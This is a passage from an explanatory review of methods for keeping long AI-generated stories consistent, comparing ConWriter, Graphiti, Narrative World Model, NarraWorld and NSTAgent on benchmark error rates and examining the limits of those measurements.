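| 3,000 words | GPT-5.4-nano | 0 → 0 | – | 0 → 0 |
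| 6,000 words | Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.411 → 0.073 | 82% | 6 → 1 |
| 6,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.642 → 0.297 | 54% | 10 or 11 → 4 |
| 6,000 words | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.253 → 0.055 | 78% | 3 → 2 |
| 12,000 words | Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.330 → 0.163 | 51% | 8 → 5 |
| 12,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.660 → 0.326 | 51% | 16 → 8 |
| 12,000 words | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.079 → 0.032 | 59% | 2 → 1 |

Very long stories also exaggerate some of the other reductions. For GPT-5.4-nano at 6,000 words, a 78% reduction means only that errors fell from three to two. ConWriter's two errors were in stories of about 22,600 and 15,400 words, so they added little to the average. One of the Qwen stories with a 12,000-word minimum ran to about 38,000 words.

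The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are more convincing. With ConWriter, the number of errors fell from at least seven to one at 3,000 words, and from about 16 to about 8 at 12,000 words. The average 12,000-word story was only 4% longer with ConWriter. Neither result is conclusive by itself. Even if the two methods were equally prone to error, 24 errors would split at least as unevenly as 16 and 8 by chance about one time in seven.

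Together, the nine settings provide better evidence. The estimated total falls from a little over 50 errors to about 23, even though ConWriter's stories were often longer. If the errors were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven only about one time in a thousand. They are not fully independent, because all nine settings use the same 20 prompts and one confused story can contain several errors. Still, ConWriter probably reduced the number of errors that o4-mini reports by roughly half.

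The true number of errors in the stories is less certain, because the judge, o4-mini, found only 55% of the errors that Li and colleagues planted to test it for ConStory-Bench. If a set of 20 stories contained two errors and the judge had a 55% chance of finding each, it would find both about 30% of the time, one about half the time and neither about 20% of the time. A difference of one error between two methods could easily be due to the judge missing an error.

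ConWriter's checker and the judge may also miss the same errors, because both rely on a language model to recognise contradictions. ConWriter may then mainly remove the contradictions that o4-mini would have reported and leave those that both miss, so the true reduction in contradictions would be smaller than the measured one. Human readers could test this, as they did for the classifier in the 2021 study.

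### Removing one part at a time

The ConWriter team removed the system's parts one at a time to find out which ones matter, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a minimum length of 3,000 words. The table adds two results from the main test at 6,000 words for comparison.

| Version | Minimum length | Average words | CED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConWriter | 3,000 | 3,643 | 0.134 |
| Without dynamic memory | 3,000 | 6,738 | 0.750 |
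| Without structured checks | 3,000 | 7,724 | 0.684 |
| Without uncertainty signals | 3,000 | 7,616 | 0.546 |
| Full ConWriter | 6,000 | 6,820 | 0.297 |
| Direct generation | 6,000 | 8,274 | 0.642 |

Removing any part raised the CED to between four and six times that of the full system. But the reduced versions also wrote stories about twice as long, so the missing part may not account for the whole increase. The paper does not explain the difference in length, and it isn't obvious why removing a cue for closer checking would double the length of a story.

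The full system's 6,000-word run is a fairer comparison because it used the same model and prompts, and its stories were nearly as long as those of the reduced versions. Its CED was 0.297, so removing a part roughly doubled the error density instead of quadrupling it. The full system made about four errors, and each reduced version made about ten.

The reduced versions did about as well as direct generation at a similar length. The ConWriter team suggests that the parts work only in combination, which may be right. For example, the checker needs a record to compare the scene with, and a record alone can't stop the model from contradicting it. It is harder to see why removing the uncertainty signals would undo nearly all the benefit when the memory and the structured checks remain. Twenty stories per version are too few to show which part matters most.

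### Costs and stronger models

Checking and repairing scenes takes many more model calls. The ConWriter team measured the cost on five continuation prompts.

| Base model | Calls per story, direct → ConWriter | Tokens per story, direct → ConWriter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 27 → 80 | 376,000 → 1,159,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 → 53 | 63,000 → 496,000 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 → 33 | 39,000 → 509,000 |

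ConWriter used 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct generation. The direct generation baseline itself took 10 to 27 calls per story, probably to reach the minimum length, so it may make different errors from a model that writes the whole story in a single call.

Choosing a more consistent base model can reduce errors more cheaply than adding ConWriter. At 12,000 words, GPT-5.4-nano had a CED of 0.079 without ConWriter, lower than Qwen3.5-Plus or DeepSeek-V4-Flash had with it. In the cost test, it used less than a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek did with ConWriter. However, a small model may write duller prose, which CED doesn't measure.

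ConWriter also had trouble with two stronger models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. When the checker reported many violations, the models sometimes failed to correct the flagged sentences, or corrected them but no longer met the required length. GPT-5 could complete the test with ConWriter at 3,000 words but not reliably at 6,000 or 12,000. The ConWriter team suggests that repeated corrections made the models focus on satisfying the checker and neglect the length requirement.

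The paper therefore leaves out GPT-5's results with ConWriter at the two longer lengths. The reductions at those lengths come only from models that could complete the process, so they are weak evidence of how ConWriter would perform with a model whose errors are hard to repair.

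## Recording who knows what: Narrative World Model and NarraWorld

A checker with only a list of true facts would accept Ines's walk straight to the hollow book, because the key is there. To catch or prevent this mistake, the fact store also has to record what each character knows. Two systems from 2026, Narrative World Model and NarraWorld, do this.

### How well models judge what a character knows

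*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 500 stories averaging 93 words. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Out of Mark's sight, Rufus stops beside a person bleeding in the leaves. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for his dog or call 911 to save the injured person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People chose the action that fits what the character knows 92% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 61% for GPT-5.4.

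Ines's search for the key is easier in one respect, because the text gives two locations, which hints that somebody may still believe the old one. Mark's story has only one version of events. GPT-5.4 scored 90% on an older test with 40-word stories about where things are. But tests of that kind ask directly what a character knows or thinks, and Yang and colleagues point out that the question cues the model to work it out. A request to write the next scene doesn't give the model that cue.

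Their second task was to detect stories in which a character acts on knowledge she can't have. Half of the 1,000 stories contained such an error. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 68% correctly, other models about 60% or fewer, and people 76%. The models' low accuracy may help explain why Wan and Chen's judge reported almost no knowledge contradictions in 10,000-word stories. If that judge is no better than the models in this test, it probably misses many such contradictions.

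As a remedy, *PICTURE* (2026) proposes telling the model what a character doesn't know instead of hiding the information from it. One of its prompts, for questions about conversations, says that a character knows everything said in the room while she is there but nothing said there after she leaves. The model then works out what the character does and doesn't know before it answers. Hiding the move wouldn't work for scene 3 anyway, because the model needs that information to describe the drawer as empty.

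### Graphiti: dates without beliefs

Both 2026 studies use Graphiti as a baseline. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe it as the knowledge graph behind Zep, a commercial memory service for chatbots and other AI agents. For each new message, Graphiti goes through these steps:

1. It stores the message in full.
2. A language model extracts the people and things in it and merges any that are already in the graph.
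3. The model extracts facts as labelled edges, with the dates on which each fact became true and stopped being true. The program also records when it added or retired the fact.
4. The model compares each new fact with similar old ones. If two facts contradict each other and their validity intervals overlap, the program ends the old fact where the new one begins.

In the Ines story, Graphiti would record that the key was in the drawer until Monday night and in the hollow book from then on. A search for the key could return both facts with their dates. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time during the search, which leaves the model to work out which fact applies.

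The last step always favours the newer fact. This works for a chatbot whose user moves to another city, but in a story it treats an error, such as a scar on the wrong hand, as a real change.

Graphiti also has no separate record of characters' beliefs. A model given both locations of the key could infer that Ines still expects it to be in the drawer, but only if its input also stated that she was absent when Tomas moved it.

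Rasmussen and colleagues tested Graphiti on questions about conversations of around 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered 71.2% correctly with about 1,600 tokens of retrieved facts and 60.2% with the whole conversation in its context window. But on questions about what the assistant had said, accuracy fell from 94.6% with the whole conversation to 80.4% with Graphiti. Fiction may suffer from the same problem, since most of what the model needs to retrieve is its own text.

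### Narrative World Model: records as of a given chapter

Saifullah and colleagues, at the audio-fiction company Pocket FM, designed Narrative World Model for long serials. Once a chapter is final, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads it and fills in typed records, which have fixed fields for each kind of information. After scene 2 of the Ines story, they might include:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Object | The key is in the hollow book. |
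| Character | Ines is in Lisbon. She knows that she put the key in the drawer, but not that Tomas moved it. |
| Event | Tomas moves the key on Monday night, and the reader learns of it in scene 2. |
| Promise | The story has yet to explain what the key opens. |

Every record includes its chapter number and the passage that supports it. If the author edits a chapter, the program extracts the chapter's facts again and invalidates later edges that depended on the old version. Pan and colleagues' pipeline lacks this step.

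The records also form a graph whose edges have validity intervals. To find the story state as of chapter n, the program selects the latest edge valid at that point, so it can return the location of an object that nobody has mentioned for twenty chapters.

If scene 5 reveals that Ines watched Tomas move the key, a query as of scene 3 excludes that record, so she still appears not to know about the move. A query after scene 5 includes the record, which can explain why she went straight to the book.

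To retrieve records, the program:

1. excludes everything from later chapters;
2. ranks the remaining nodes by shared words and by similarity of meaning, then merges the two rankings;
3. adds the edges of the highest-ranked nodes and whatever those edges lead to;
4. ranks the results again and cuts them to a fixed size.

The third step can find facts that the request doesn't mention. A plan for scene 3 may say only that Ines goes to fetch the key, but an edge for the move would lead from the key to Tomas.

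### Answers instead of chapters

Saifullah and colleagues tested whether their system retrieves the right facts by asking questions about existing novels, without having it write any chapters. Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question using only what a given system had retrieved from the chapters up to a certain point, and had to abstain if that wasn't enough evidence. In a story where twins secretly swap places, for example, it had to say what their father wrongly concludes from watching one of them and why his conclusions are unreliable.

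The private test has 176 questions about five serials of 50 chapters each, and every question requires evidence from at least two chapters. The public test has 576 questions about twelve out-of-copyright books. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Source of evidence | Private, 176 questions | Public, 576 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of the original text | 0.176 | 0.314 |
| GraphRAG, a graph of entities and events | 0.188 | 0.351 |
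| Narrative World Model, without a search | 0.358 | 0.464 |
| Graphiti | 0.574 | 0.516 |
| Narrative World Model, with its search | 0.898 | 0.625 |

Narrative World Model outscored Graphiti by 32 percentage points on the private questions but by only 11 on the public ones. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Still, Graphiti correctly answered 93 public questions that Narrative World Model got wrong, while Narrative World Model correctly answered 156 that Graphiti got wrong.

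The private questions favour Narrative World Model by design. They cover who knows what, when the reader learns of an event, and how a story fulfils what it has set up, all of which its records cover. The researchers also removed every question that a single retrieved passage of 360 words could answer, which puts the passage-retrieval baseline at a disadvantage. They disclose both choices, but outsiders can't repeat the private test because the books and the production system are proprietary.

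The scoring rule is crude because it accepts any answer that contains at least half of the important words in the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is "Ines believes the key is in the drawer" and the model answers "Ines knows the key is no longer in the drawer". The model's answer gets her belief wrong, but it would probably pass because it contains "Ines", "key" and "drawer".

But this rule probably doesn't explain the gap. The model using Graphiti's evidence abstained on all 64 private questions that Narrative World Model answered and Graphiti missed. The gap was also larger with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reader, at 0.841 to 0.432.

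*Staying In Character* (2026) uses a multiple-choice test, which avoids matching words. It contains 4,386 questions about eight novels, each addressed to a character at a particular point in the story. In 1,944 of them, the character has no access to the fact, so the correct choice is "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge." This tests ignorance better than false belief. If somebody asked Ines on Tuesday where the key was, the correct choice under the test's rules would be to decline, but in the story she would confidently say it was in the drawer.

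### Is the store or the search responsible?

Without its search, Narrative World Model scored only 0.358 on the private questions, although it used the same records. The records ran to about 228,000 characters, but every system had a limit of 12,000, so the program cut them off after roughly the first three chapters and discarded about 95%. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model could find the answer if it received the full store.

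The result therefore shows that a system with little room for evidence must choose it well, but it doesn't show how well a model would do with all the records in its context window.

Saifullah and colleagues examined the 101 questions that the system answered with the search but not without it. In 84 cases, the necessary fact was in the part that had been cut off, and in only two was it missing from the store. The low number of missing facts is weak evidence that the store is complete, because if the search found enough evidence to answer a question, the fact was almost certainly in the store.

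Another experiment casts doubt on the importance of the record types. When the researchers removed the type labels from the retrieved records, accuracy was 0.909, compared with 0.898 with the labels. They also rebuilt the search on a graph without types, and accuracy rose from 0.807 to 0.886. (This version used a different embedding model, so only the two scores within it are comparable.)

The benefit must therefore come from something other than the labels, most likely from the extraction model recording secrets and revelations and the search finding them. A general-purpose graph might do as well if its extraction instructions covered the same information, but the study did not test one.

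### NarraWorld: four views of one story

NarraWorld also records what characters know, and its developers tested it on newly written stories. After each new passage, a language model identifies the people and things in it and extracts events and facts, along with the passages that support them. It then determines which characters saw each event, heard about it or worked it out. Finally, it updates the unresolved parts of the plot.

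All of this goes into one graph, from which the program derives four views. After scene 2, they might look like this:

| View | Ines story |
|---|---|
| World facts | The key is in the hollow book. It was in the drawer until Monday night. |
| Beliefs | Ines: the key is in the drawer. Tomas: the key is in the hollow book. |
| Open developments | Tomas has hidden the key, and Ines has yet to discover this. |
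| Possible continuations | Ines finds the drawer empty and questions Tomas, or he confesses first. |

Tomas's belief changes because he moved the key himself. Nothing connects Ines to the move, so she keeps her earlier belief. A possible continuation becomes a world fact only if it happens in a later scene.

The instructions tell the model not to assume that a spoken claim is true, or that the speaker or the listener believes it.

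The model also shouldn't record that a character is unaware of something unless the passage establishes it. Otherwise, it might record that Ines didn't know it was raining in Lisbon just because no sentence described her looking out of the window. Narrative World Model, by contrast, has a field for what each character doesn't know. The writing model is less likely to overlook an explicit entry, but the extraction model has more chances to make mistakes.

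NarraWorld groups events into scenes, scenes into plotlines and connected plotlines into plots, and it links every level back to the source text. In the Ines story, hiding the key, moving it and searching for it would form a plotline. The program can retrieve the whole plotline, then expand it into individual events and beliefs.

Before each passage, a planning model receives the writing request and a short preview of the memory, including a list of all the characters. It identifies the information needed for the passage, and the program then searches for it. If the request is only "Ines goes to fetch the key", the planning model can use the preview to identify Tomas as relevant and include both characters' beliefs in the search.

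### Results on ConStory-Bench

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* compares NarraWorld with other systems on 200 prompts from ConStory-Bench. GPT-5 wrote each story in five to eight parts, with a target of 8,800 words, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results. In every condition, GPT-5 received a "scaffold" that includes an outline, a rolling summary and recent text. The "Scaffold Only" condition adds nothing else, while "Full Context" adds everything written so far.

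| Condition | CED | Average tokens of retrieved memory |
|---|---|---|
| NarraWorld | 0.185 | 3,231 |
| Full Context | 0.200 | – |
| Graphiti | 0.385 | 5,971 |
| StructMem | 0.450 | 3,891 |
| Mem0 | 0.955 | 2,179 |
| AriGraph | 1.125 | 3,050 |
| Scaffold Only | 1.350 | – |

These densities can be compared only with one another. They show that using a graph does not guarantee consistency. AriGraph, which links entities and events in a graph, did worse than Mem0, which stores separate facts, and much worse than StructMem, which groups related events. Graphiti supplied nearly twice as much text as NarraWorld but had twice the error density.

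Much of NarraWorld's advantage comes from good selection. When the planner couldn't see the preview of the memory, CED rose from 0.185 to 0.315, although the store was the same. That is not far below Graphiti's 0.385.

The developers also tested versions of the system with parts removed. A language model rated the quality of the stories, each at least 40,000 words long, and the full system scored 90.2 out of 100.

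| Part removed | Overall quality |
|---|---|
| Possible continuations | 88.7 |
| Character beliefs | 86.0 |
| Grouping into scenes, plotlines and plots | 81.1 |

Without the belief records, the score for dialogue fell by 11 points and the score for believable actions by 8, while coherence fell by less than 4. This is reasonable evidence that the belief records help with characters. Overall quality fell by 4.2 points, also more than the 2.6-point range across three runs of the full system. But the ratings measure how good the writing seems, so they don't show how often characters acted on secrets they couldn't know.

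NarraWorld still made simple errors. In one story, it correctly brought back an unfinished drawing of a fox and a father's promise to give his child space, but it changed the sketchbook's cover from green to blue.

### If the whole story fits in the context window

The most obvious objection to these systems is that a current model can read the whole story instead. On ConStory-Bench, this worked almost as well as NarraWorld, with a CED of 0.200 against 0.185 (lower is better).

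Even this small difference may be due to story length. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* also reports the average of words / (1 + errors), which ConStory-Bench uses to rank stories. It is 10,520 for NarraWorld and 9,848 for Full Context. This average can't exceed the average story length, so both methods' stories must have averaged well over the target of 8,800 words. If stories by the same method had similar lengths and few had more than one error, the figures are consistent with about 44 errors in 200 stories for each method. NarraWorld's lower error density would then come entirely from its longer stories.

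In the small human check, readers confirmed one error in twelve stories for each of these two methods, and three for Graphiti.

The results for the longer stories are also inconclusive. NarraWorld scored higher overall than Full Context, 90.2 to 85.0, but more than half of the gap came from one of the five story openings. For world-building and coherence, the category closest to consistency, human readers preferred Full Context by 88 to 86. The automatic judge rated each chapter and then a summary of the whole story, which is a poor way to find a detail in chapter 12 that contradicts chapter 2.

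The question-answering test supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 85.2% of the private questions correctly when Saifullah and colleagues gave it all the earlier chapters, and 89.8% when they gave it retrieved records, a difference that is not statistically significant. When given only the chapters that contained the answer, it got every question right. Irrelevant chapters therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, but the search also misses some of the evidence.

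The retrieved records were far shorter than the full text. They were limited to 12,000 characters, or about 3,000 tokens, while the chapters averaged about 80,000 tokens, or about 27 times as many. The paper gives the ratio as about seven, apparently because the 12,000 characters were counted as tokens.

This saving has to cover the cost of building the store. NarraWorld makes about 200 model calls per story. Without a store, a model that writes 8,800 words in eight equal parts rereads only about 31,000 words in total, so rereading the full text is almost certainly cheaper. For a novel of 100,000 words in forty chapters, the model would reread nearly two million words, and a store could save money, but neither study generated stories that long.

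Scaffold Only did much worse than Full Context, so a store may be valuable when the full text is unavailable. But Wan and Chen found that a rolling summary was slightly better than writing the whole story in one call. The two studies disagree and used different models and summaries, so it is hard to say how much a store adds to a good summary.

None of these comparisons properly tests the main reason for recording beliefs. A model given the full text is told where Tomas put the key but must infer that Ines doesn't know. ConStory-Bench barely covers mistakes of this kind, and models are poor at detecting them. A better test would plant a secret in each story, have a model write the next scene from either the full text or a belief record, and have people check whether any character acts on the secret before learning it.

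### False facts from extraction

A fact store can also introduce errors. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG*, Lin (2026) built a graph of dated facts from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel with 120 chapters and about 400 named characters. DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted the facts, and a program checked them against rules about family relationships, servants and titles.

The most common error was a wrong chapter number, which affected 1,099 of 2,497 triples. The prompt didn't give the chapter number, and its example contained the value "chapter: 1", which the model copied in 54 chapters. A store with this error could give a model writing chapter 2 information about a death in chapter 98. Every triple included a quotation, so a program could find the right chapter by searching the novel for the quoted words. The links to source text in Narrative World Model and NarraWorld would allow the same repair.

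A check of 98 facts and events extracted from three chapters found ten that were still wrong after the dates had been repaired. The program's rules had caught none of them. Five gave a false relation, such as listing a grandparent as a parent, four had inaccurate quotations, and one had the wrong type.

If 5% of a store's entries are false and the model receives 20 of them for a scene, the chance that at least one is false is

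```
1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64
```

This is only a rough guide, because the three chapters are full of family relationships and prose written by a model may be easier to process. Many false entries would also be harmless in a given scene. But the store doesn't show the writing model which entries are false, and a checker that relies on the same store may change a correct scene to match a false entry.

The program also merged different characters. It treated forms of address such as "aunt" and "second master" as names, and in one case it combined five characters into one. In a store that records beliefs, such a merger would give each character the others' knowledge. If the program confused Ines with a maid who saw Tomas move the key, Ines would seem to know where it was.

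Other facts never entered the graph. The first version extracted about twenty triples per chapter, and the necessary passage was missing for two of three test questions about time. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar problem in HippoRAG, another graph memory, where many errors now come from extracting entities rather than from searching the graph.

Lin later raised the number of triples per chapter and made the search also return the text around each fact. On 120 new questions, the system reproduced 73.3% of the answers, compared with 67.5% for a simpler method that searched the novel's text directly. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two scored almost the same for accuracy when graded by an independent model, at 86.6% and 85.0%.

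## A short typed record instead of a graph: NSTAgent

To use a graph, a program has to split prose into triples, merge names and search the result, and each step can introduce errors. Wan and Chen's NSTAgent (Narrative State Tracking Agent) avoids most of these steps. After the model writes a chapter, it updates a list of facts. The prompt for the next chapter includes the whole list, so the system doesn't have to search for relevant entries.

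The NSTAgent paper criticizes graph-based systems for the resources they need and for letting a program select the facts by matching names, so the writing model can't retrieve any others. Rolling summaries need fewer resources but lose details, as Saifullah and colleagues also point out.

### Three lists

The record has three lists. The first describes each character's current situation, and the second contains past events that the outline leaves out. The third contains promises, which Wan and Chen call future requirements, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question.

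Suppose the outline says only that Ines hides a key, Tomas moves it, Ines looks for it and she then sails to New York. After scene 2, the record might be:

```
CHARACTERS
Ines:   In Lisbon. Wants to keep the key safe. Trusts Tomas.
        Believes the key is in the drawer. Scar on her left hand.
Tomas:  In Lisbon. Knows the key is in the hollow book.
        Is hiding this from Ines.
```

PAST EVENTS
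ines_hides_key:   On Monday, Ines put the brass key in a drawer.
tomas_moves_key:  On Monday night, Tomas moved the key from the
                  drawer into a hollow book.

PROMISES
ines_finds_out:   Ines must discover that the key has moved.
what_key_opens:   The story must reveal what the key opens.
```

This record consists of ordinary text entries, with no edges or validity intervals. Ines's false belief is part of her snapshot, so the model receives it along with the key's real location.

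The record has no separate list for objects or rules of the world, so the model has to infer where the key is from the events and the characters' snapshots. The length of the voyage isn't an event, so it may not be recorded at all.

The model may also drop the scar later, because it replaces a character's whole snapshot whenever anything about her changes. A snapshot is therefore like a rolling summary of one character, with a similar risk of losing details.

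The record can also become long. At the end of one 110,700-word story, it contained 17 snapshots, 153 past events and 6 open promises, which totaled about 18,500 words, a sixth of the story's length.

### Writing one chapter

The model first plans all the chapters, and the outline then stays fixed. Each chapter goes through these steps:

1. The model receives the user's request, the full outline, the record and the chapter's target length, but no earlier prose.
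2. If it needs more, it can reread up to three earlier chapters and run up to five searches. Each search matches words and returns the eight best passages, usually of three sentences each.
3. It submits the chapter. A program counts the words and rejects the draft if it is more than 20% too long or too short.
4. It can correct up to three exact passages in this chapter or earlier ones, but only to fix errors of fact or continuity.
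5. It updates the record once.

In scene 3, Ines opens the drawer and finds it empty. The model then replaces her snapshot, adds the discovery to the events if the outline doesn't cover it, and removes "ines_finds_out" from the promises. In general, the update works like this:

```
characters  = old snapshots, with the rewritten ones replaced
past events = old events + new events
promises    = (old promises + new promises) − kept promises
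```

Corrections come before the update, so a corrected error doesn't enter the record. But checking earlier chapters is optional for the model, and it seldom corrects anything. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 2.3 corrections per 100,000-word story, and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.1.

### How rewriting changes a fact

Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with a rolling summary. Both methods used the same model and outline, but the writer with the summary couldn't look anything up.

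In one fantasy story, the hero Kaelen carries a stone that sings when it meets another of the chosen heroes. In the version written with the rolling summary, the stone sings in the third and fourth chapters. By the ninth, the summary described it as humming and pulsing but never having sung for Kaelen. The model then wrote that the stone was singing for the first time since a much earlier event. The summary was 2,644 words long and had no word limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the change. NSTAgent recorded each time the stone sang as a separate past event, which later updates didn't change.

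Numbers can change in the same way. In the story about the videotape, where characters prove who they are by giving their birth dates, Dr Vale says she was born in 1961. The summary later gave "approximately 1963", and near the end the model wrote 6 February 1963. Daniel's birthday changed from 14 March to 17 October 1994. With NSTAgent, Vale's snapshots kept the year she had given, and the judge reported 10 contradictions in the last four chapters instead of 25.

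Research on other tasks also suggests that repeatedly rewriting a record damages it. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 turned correct solutions to 19 puzzles into notes. It could solve all 19 puzzles without notes, and it still solved them all with notes made from all the solutions at once. But when it revised the notes after every puzzle for ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the puzzles. These notes contained lessons about solving puzzles, so they are only loosely comparable to facts in a story.

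Chatbot memory is a closer parallel. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) planted facts in a series of 50 conversations and measured how many were missing from the model's memory at the end. Rewritten summaries had lost 56% of the facts with GPT-6 Luna and 60% with Claude Haiku 5.5. Notes that the models managed themselves, which are closer to NSTAgent's record, had lost 9% and 1%. The summaries had a word budget, though, so a summary without one might lose less.

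Keeping a fact in a separate entry preserves it even when it is wrong. In a horror story that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with NSTAgent, a bishop is named Armitage in the opening chapter but Haldane from the fifth chapter on. The model recorded an event under the new name, and the name Armitage never appeared again. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story, compared with 6 in the version written with a summary. Wan and Chen chose this story as NSTAgent's worst result with this model at 10,000 words. They suggest checking new entries against the earlier text, which NSTAgent doesn't do.

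Training may also make the updates more accurate. Wan and Chen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a reward based half on the accuracy of its updates and half on the consistency and quality of its chapters. After 48 training steps, contradictions fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words. The test covered only 20 prompts, and it doesn't show whether better updates or better prose caused the drop.

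### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

The main experiment used 100 prompts from ConStory-Bench's generation task, but only 50 of them for the 100,000-word stories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked roughly the last 10,000 words of each story for contradictions with everything before them. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Target length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary → NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary → NSTAgent |
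|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.171 → 6.392 | 6.653 → 6.826 |
| 20,000 words | 10.917 → 8.350 | 8.972 → 7.698 |
| 50,000 words | 11.458 → 8.906 | 9.095 → 7.695 |
| 100,000 words | 11.820 → 7.239 | 9.369 → 7.218 |

With DeepSeek, NSTAgent did better at every length, and at 100,000 words its density was 39% lower. With Luna, the two methods were level at 10,000 words, apparently because a strong model can fit most of what matters in a short story into a summary. At 100,000 words, NSTAgent's density was 23% lower. NSTAgent also scored about 0.2 points out of 10 higher for writing quality at that length with both models.

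Chance is unlikely to explain the difference at 100,000 words. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, runs from 2.9 to 6.4 fewer contradictions with DeepSeek and from 0.9 to 3.5 fewer with Luna. The advantage remains when the shorter stories are limited to the same 50 prompts. But if each error subtype counts only once per story, Luna's difference at 100,000 words shrinks to 0.88 and is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

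The result for Luna at 20,000 words is weaker than it looks. The judged part averaged 10,400 words with NSTAgent and 9,600 with the summary, and a judge tends to report fewer errors per word in a longer passage. The densities correspond to about 8.0 contradictions with NSTAgent and 8.6 with the summary, a difference of only 7%.

The judge also belongs to the same model family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the three judges favoured their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but the third was 2.8 points harsher on its own. Such a bias could distort a comparison between DeepSeek and Luna, but it can't easily explain NSTAgent's lead, because the same model wrote both sets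 of stories in each comparison.

NSTAgent still makes many errors. If the last chapters are typical, the judge would report about 72 contradictions in a 100,000-word story, or one every 1,400 words. The number of distinct mistakes is probably lower, because the judge reported each planted contradiction under about four subtypes. If it did the same with ordinary mistakes, the story would contain about 18.

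The experiment provides little evidence about graphs in long fiction, because it included only one graph system, DOME, and only at 10,000 words. A graph system with better extraction than DOME's might match or beat NSTAgent.

A smaller study also supports keeping a structured record in long stories. *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGNET, in which a separate model proposes each character's actions and a shared record stores the results. The record is technically a graph, but new values overwrite old ones. In stories of 50,000 to 60,000 words, two LLM judges made an average of 86 critical comments per MAGNET story, compared with 201 for Claude Opus 4.7 writing alone and about 105 for each of two other multi-agent systems. The study had only five stories per length. The comments also covered matters such as rhythm and clarity, so the totals don't measure contradictions.

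### What the record and the earlier text each catch

Unlike a rolling summary, NSTAgent has the model keep a record and lets it consult the earlier prose. To separate their effects, Wan and Chen removed one at a time and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 20,000-word stories. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Subtype | Full NSTAgent | Without the record | Without access to earlier text | Rolling summary |
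|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| Names | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Abandoned plot elements | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Geography | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Duration | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Appearance | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Quantity | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.69 | 1.68 |
| All 19 subtypes | 8.350 | 9.400 | 9.786 | 10.917 |

Removing either the record or access to the earlier text made the stories significantly less consistent. The record seems most useful for plot elements that the story would otherwise abandon. Access to the earlier text seems to help more with geography and durations, which depend on exact wording that the record may not contain. Both help with names and with what characters remember.

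The frequency of quantity errors hardly changes in any version. The record has no list for numbers, and the model has to predict which ones will matter later.

Wan and Chen conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the record, partly because NSTAgent beat the summary even without access to earlier text. But its lead over the summary was slightly larger without the record than without the earlier text. They also point out that Luna rarely searches. Yet Luna reread 28 chapters per 100,000-word story, compared with 4 per 10,000-word story, and NSTAgent's advantage with Luna grew over the same range. They didn't repeat the ablation with Luna or on longer stories, so it isn't clear whether the record or access to earlier text matters more in a novel.

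The amount of text may matter too. At 100,000 words, the average model call had about 29,000 tokens of input with NSTAgent and 13,500 with the summary. The model was told to keep the summary compact, and in the videotape story it was only 4,278 words long near the end. A summary as long as NSTAgent's record might preserve more birth dates, but Wan and Chen didn't test one.

### Promises the story doesn't keep

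A story without contradictions can still disappoint readers if it never reveals what the key opens. ConStory-Bench counts this as an abandoned plot element. In the rolling-summary version of the story about the singing stone, the villains vow to wait for the heroes "at every facet" but never reappear. In the NSTAgent version, the model created sixteen promises and had marked all of them as kept by the final chapter.

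The overall effect is smaller. At 100,000 words, the density of abandoned plot elements fell from 1.18 to 0.85 with DeepSeek but only from 1.94 to 1.90 with Luna. With either model, the record still had about nine open promises at the end of an average story. Some of these may be deliberate loose ends, or promises that the model fulfilled but did not remove from the record. But the model probably received others with every chapter and never acted on them.

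One reason may be that an entry doesn't specify when the promise is due. Yun, Zhou and colleagues divide each promise into a setup, a trigger and a payoff in *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (2026). In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the setup is that Sir Henry's boot disappears. The trigger is the discovery that there is a hound and that the villain needs something with Sir Henry's scent. The payoff is the revelation that the villain stole the boot to train the hound. For Ines's key, the trigger might be finding a locked box in New York. A program would hold the promise until she found the box, then require the payoff.

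In their first test, Yun and colleagues cut off book summaries just before a payoff and had models continue them. With their method, GPT-4.1-mini's score for matching the original payoff rose from 0.57 to 0.91, where 1 is a full match. But the method includes the expected payoff in the prompt, so the gain mostly shows that the model can follow an instruction.

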